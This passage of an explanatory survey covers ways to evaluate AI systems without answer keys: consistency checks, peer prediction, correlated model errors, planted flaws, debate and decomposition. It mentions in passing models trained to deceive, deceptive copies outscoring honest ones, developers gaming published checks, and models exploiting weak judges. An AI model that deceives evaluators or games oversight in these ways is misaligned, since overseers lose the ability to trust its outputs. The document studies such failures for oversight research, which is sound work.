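The check shows the manager, before the project starts, that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one. Raising P(A) to 0.8, raising P(B given A) to about 0.67, or lowering P(A and B) to 0.3 would remove the contradiction.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general method. The evaluator starts with a rule that the correct answers must obey, whatever they are, then writes related questions, puts them to the model separately and lists the answers that break the rule. At least one answer in each violation must be wrong.

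Even when nobody knows the right answer, evaluators can find errors by checking whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. Researchers tried this on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, so no person can reliably grade its ratings of individual positions. Leela rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't affect the result, so the rating should stay the same. Yet among 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black, but playing it cut Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%.

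Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that deliberately looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a model that passes random checks may still have serious faults.

Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models on forecasts. The table shows how often the models strongly violated each rule. For the last column, GPT-4 was told to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

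| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Sports records never get worse, and running totals never fall | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Both ways of calculating P(A and B) match | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last row looks worse partly because its threshold is stricter. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the mismatch before comparing it with 0.2, so a difference of 4 percentage points counts as a strong violation, compared with 20 in the first two rows.

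The special instructions nearly eliminated violations of the rule they targeted but didn't reduce violations of the other rules. A developer who trained a model on a published list of checks could get the same result, and the model's score would then overstate how coherent its forecasts are.

### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is most useful to an evaluator if it predicts accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with eight language models and questions whose outcomes were already known. It measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose the manager's model would trade at its own probabilities. The trader sells it a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if A and B both happen, then spends 30 of those cents on a ticket that pays 50 cents if A happens. If A happens, the trader uses the 50 cents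 to buy a ticket that pays $1 if B happens, which covers the ticket the trader sold. The trader keeps 10 cents whatever happens. The paper's formula uses the same idea but gives more weight to contradictions near 0% and 100%.

They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Violations of the product rule in the manager's example correlated strongly with inaccuracy, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Violations of the rule about opposites were a poor guide to inaccuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions.

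A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies the rules about opposites and rewording without knowing anything. It fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, which may help explain why that rule was more informative. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so part of the correlation between the two reflects general ability. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to fit one rule, the forecasts became more consistent with that rule but didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other rules.

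Consistent answers can still be wrong. The manager's model would pass the check with forecasts of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and also with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, although the two sets might lead to opposite decisions. A physicist in 1880 could have given consistent answers about light while believing in the aether. In another of Fluri and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. These cases reveal an error, but the other 1,482 decisions aren't necessarily right, since a model that refused bail to everyone would have passed every check.

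### Rewarding information instead of agreement

If an evaluator rewards judges for agreeing with one another, two judges can earn the full reward by calling every answer "good" without reading it. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) proposes rewarding two judges for agreeing about the same answer, then subtracting how often their verdicts would match anyway. The evaluator can estimate that rate by comparing one judge's verdict on one answer with the other's verdict on a different answer.

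In the table, half the answers are good, half are long, and length has nothing to do with quality.

| Two judges | Agree on the same answer | Agree on different answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Each is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| Both say "good" to long answers and "bad" to short ones | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The correction removes the reward for always saying "good". This is the basic idea of *peer prediction*, which scores a report by how much information it carries about other people's reports. Kong (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, shows that several earlier schemes are versions of the same rule, which pays each judge for the *mutual information* between the judge's report and a peer's. One way to measure this compares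 how often each pair of verdicts occurs with how often it would occur if the judges were unrelated:

Information = ½ × the sum, over all pairs of verdicts, of |P(x and y) − P(x) × P(y)|

If both judges always say "good", the only pair that occurs has probability 1. The product of the judges' separate probabilities is also 1, so the information is zero. For the judges who are right 80% of the time, each matching pair has probability 0.34 and each mismatched pair 0.16, compared with 0.25 if the judges were unrelated. Each of the four pairs therefore differs from 0.25 by 0.09, so the information is ½ × 4 × 0.09 = 0.18, the same as the score in the table.

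A judge can't increase this quantity by distorting a report using only what that judge already knows, so the method discourages laziness and random lying. Its main weakness appears in the third row of the table, where judges who look only at length score far higher than the honest ones, because their verdicts carry a lot of information about each other and none about quality. The score also stays the same if both judges swap the words "good" and "bad", since the pattern of agreement doesn't change. An evaluator needs some outside evidence to know what the shared information is about.

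### Peer prediction with language models

Long answers rarely match word for word, so an evaluator can't just count exact matches. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) instead asks a language model whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same news article. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 80% of the same-source pairs and rejects 70% of the others, the score is 0.5.

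Robertson and Koyejo created about 30 artificial writers for each task, some faithful to the source and others careless or deliberately misleading. For translations and summaries, a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one problematic response in 70% to 77% of comparisons. For peer reviews of scientific papers, which depend more on judgement, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The method assumes that sharing more information about the source makes a response better, but they didn't test a writer who pads a summary with useless details from the source to raise the score.

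Another version measures how well one answer helps to predict another. In the procedure of Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, two models answer the same question, and a third, often much weaker, model does the following:

1. It estimates the probability of the second model's answer.
2. It reads the first model's answer and estimates that probability again.
3. The first model earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.

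If the first model's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the model gains about 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1, the model loses about 0.69. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of models, so each model receives a score without an answer key.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honest answers are an equilibrium, so no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. In one experiment, they trained a model to deceive, then retrained it with peer-prediction scores from a model about one-sixtieth its size. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. Asking a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly worked less well.

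The results varied greatly by subject. The correlation between the models' average scores and their true accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked best in a field where answer keys are plentiful. The results also depended on which model made the predictions. Scores from a model with half a billion parameters had a weak positive correlation with correctness (0.19), but scores from a model with 7 billion had a weak negative correlation (−0.16). Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the predictor by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method may still need some known answers.

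The method can also reward deception. In a test with four copies of one model, the honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three. Using a smaller predictor mostly avoided this failure. Such a failure doesn't require deliberate collusion, because models that share an honest mistake can also predict each other's answers.

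### How often models make the same mistake

Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The correlation among accurate models is more worrying because evaluators would most like to use those models as judges.

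A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Many items were ambiguous, so some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, but the models' unanimity was clearly weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would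 be.

Forecasts can overlap even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical human crowds. By the same formula, the three forecasts together are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use consistency checks to expose some of these shared mistakes. They ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, which reveals the error. In the other 4, they accept only the false claim, so the evaluator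 sees two consistent models in full agreement. The evaluator can't find those four errors by analyzing the same verdicts further without assuming which claims are true.

On three sets of harder questions, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. The consistency check gave lower bounds of only 2% to 11%.

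Choosing models from different families helped less than one might expect, because the share of false claims that both models accept also depends on each model's own error rate. If two models each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is r, the share they both accept is 0.01 + 0.09 × r. That is 1% if their errors are unrelated, 3.7% if r is 0.3 and 10% if their errors are identical. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. When the models came from different families, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate second model would often help more than one from a different family.

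### Questions that somebody can settle

Researchers can measure how well a grading method works on questions nobody can settle by substituting questions with known answers. They hide those answers from the people or models doing the grading and use them only to score the graders.

Some questions that are hard for the grader are easy for an expert. To test whether an AI assistant helps people judge medical advice, researchers could ask people without medical training to grade a model's answers, with and without the assistant, and compare their verdicts with physicians'. This approach is called *sandwiching*. Leike (2023) notes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it works only where researchers have experts they can trust. If the physicians shared a misconception, an assistant that led everyone to it would get a perfect score.

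Leike prefers to plant flaws in real answers. Researchers make a subtly worse copy of each answer and show each reviewer either the original or the flawed copy at random. The reviewer has to decide which it is or, better, point out the flaw. Nobody needs to know how good the original was, because the researchers know they made the copy worse.

This test needs the originals as well as the flawed copies. Suppose reviewers flag 40% of the flawed copies and 10% of the originals, and an assistant raises these figures to 65% and 35%. Reviewers now catch many more flaws, but the difference is still 30 points, so the assistant may only have made them more suspicious. Asking reviewers to identify the specific flaw helps show whether they found it or were just more suspicious. Planted flaws can also differ from natural ones. Flaws planted by a person may be too obvious, and if a model plants them,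 an assistant built on a similar model might detect the style of the change rather than the error itself.

If planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones, that difference affects estimates of how many flaws remain. If reviewers catch 60% of planted flaws and find 12 natural ones in 100 answers, there are probably about 20 natural flaws in total, provided that both kinds are equally likely to be found. If natural flaws are only half as likely to be found, there are about 40.

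Research completed after a model's training data ends provides harder questions, and the model can't have memorised the results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking non-experts to solve such problems with help from AI agents, using different ways of dividing and reviewing the work. Researchers could then see which arrangement most often leads to the correct result. Tests on older models could draw on more finished research, because their training data ends earlier. But researchers must keep the agents from finding the published answers online. Finished projects are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to complete and publish successful work.

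### Waiting for the outcome

Events eventually supply the correct answers to forecasting questions, so nobody has to write them. An evaluator records the model's probabilities, waits for the outcomes and calculates a Brier score. To get results sooner, Paleka and colleagues used articles about recent events to write 2,621 questions whose answers the tested models couldn't have seen in training. They also published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts for 2028. Researchers can use these checks now and compare the results with the real outcomes later.

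One outcome reveals little about a forecast's accuracy, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. If a model gives 100 unrelated events a 70% chance each, and those probabilities are correct, between about 61 and 79 of the events will usually happen. Testers could therefore easily miss that a model was 10 points too confident. If all the events depend on the same election, the 100 forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

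Acting on a forecast can also prevent anyone from checking it. If the manager funds only the proposals that the model recommends, nobody learns how the others would have turned out. Fluri and colleagues mention the same problem in court, where if a suspect is in jail, nobody can check a prediction that they would reoffend. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts, for example if the manager cuts a project's budget because the model predicts that it will fail. To avoid both problems, the manager could keep the forecasts sealed and fund some proposals at random, but few organisations would accept the cost.

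### From settled questions to unsettled ones

Suppose an assistant helps ordinary readers find 80% of the errors that experts can find. For that figure to apply to errors that no expert can find, those errors must be equally easy to detect with the assistant's help. This is doubtful, because everyone who looked for them has missed them. Reweighting the results can't correct for this, because the test contains no such errors.

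Researchers can at least measure how performance changes as questions become harder. If an assistant helps readers catch 90% of the errors that a specialist sees at once, 75% of those that take a specialist a day to find, and 60% of those that took the field a year, its success rate on unsettled questions is probably lower. But researchers can't reliably estimate how much lower from this trend, because performance could fall faster on questions that nobody can yet answer.

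If a grading method misses errors that an expert can point out, there is little reason to trust it with errors that experts miss. A method that catches them all has passed a necessary test but may still fail on the harder errors, so a poor result is better evidence than a good one of how a method will perform where experts can't check it.

### Letting a weaker judge check the parts

Many tasks are easier to check with help. A programmer may overlook a bug in a large program but can often confirm it quickly once someone names the faulty line and an input that triggers it. Leike's proposal builds on this by having a model critique another model's work and a person check only the faults the critique mentions. In an experiment that Leike describes, people who read such critiques found modestly more flaws in summaries written by AI, summaries written by people and summaries with planted flaws.

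*Decomposition* splits a judgement into parts. The manager's question about the proposal could become four claims: nobody has done this work before, the pilot result is real, the method will work on larger problems, and success would be useful. Someone can check the first by searching the literature and the second by rerunning the pilot, but the other two still require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition will often leave parts like these, and that it is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

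In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's weakest points. The judge may then need to examine only the step the argument depends on. For example, if one model shows that the pilot used the wrong data, the manager can reject the proposal without understanding the rest. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and others in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. A false claim might win if its flaw takes pages to explain, or if both debaters share the mistake and neither raises it.

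Asking a narrower question can help model judges catch errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples of false claims made by altering true ones. One named Elton John, instead of Bruce Springsteen, as the MusiCares charity's 2013 person of the year. Three model judges accepted the claim, but all three rejected it when they had a trusted reference to compare it with. Because the judges agreed when they had no reference, a system that called in a person only when judges disagreed would have missed the error. These are selected examples and don't give a success rate. The improvement also required a trusted document, and none exists for deciding whether a new research direction is worthwhile.

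Leike imagines repeating the process in levels. People train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those tasks, and so on. For instance, if the proof of a bug is a complicated test program, another assistant could help check the test. It is hard to know when to trust each assistant. A model might recognise that a task is too hard for its current judges and exploit that, and an error at one level could affect every level above it.

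### Putting the parts back together

Even correct judgements of the parts can produce a wrong overall conclusion. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of each of the manager's four claims, and the proposal needs all of them to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 90%, and if at most one can be false, it is 60%. The four judgements are therefore compatible with any probability from 60% to 90%.

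Bowkis and colleagues think this problem is worse when people combine evidence that an AI system is safe. Debate turns a claim into a chain of deductions, in which one bad step refutes the conclusion. In a safety assessment, people instead weigh many uncertain results that share methods and assumptions.

Checking the results in pairs may not reveal that the tests' errors are related. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous model half the time. Tests 1 and 2 are independent, and test 3 misses the model whenever the other two give the same result. Any two of the tests look independent, but all three miss the model 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected from three independent tests.

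Bowkis and colleagues propose three methods, which they haven't tested. The first is to map which results depend on which assumptions, as safety engineers already do with diagrams called Bayesian belief networks. The second is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people could check more thoroughly. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, which would show how much information those studies had kept. The third is to test agents on sets of related events whose outcomes later become known, to see whether they can combine connected evidence at all.

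The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Answers that can't all be right | The rule truly applies to the questions | Several model answers per check, and some care in writing the questions |
| Peer prediction | Lazy, random or isolated misleading answers | What the answers share is mostly truth, not common mistakes | Two or more participants, and about two to three times the computing of a model judge in Qiu and colleagues' example |
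| Questions an expert can settle | Errors that the grader misses and the expert catches | The experts are right, and the results carry over to harder questions | Expert time for the answer key |
| Planted flaws | Whether reviewers notice known faults | Planted flaws resemble natural ones | Writing subtle flaws, plus reviews of both originals and flawed copies |
| Finished research | Poor judgement on problems that were recently open | The model hasn't seen the result, and the result is correct | Project records, long agent runs and a steady supply of new projects |
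| Delayed outcomes | Inaccurate or overconfident forecasts | Outcomes are observable, and the forecast doesn't change them | Months or years of waiting, and many unrelated events |
| Critiques, debate and decomposition | Faults that a judge can confirm once someone points them out | Someone raises the important fault, and the judge can combine the parts correctly | Extra model runs, and human time for each disputed part |
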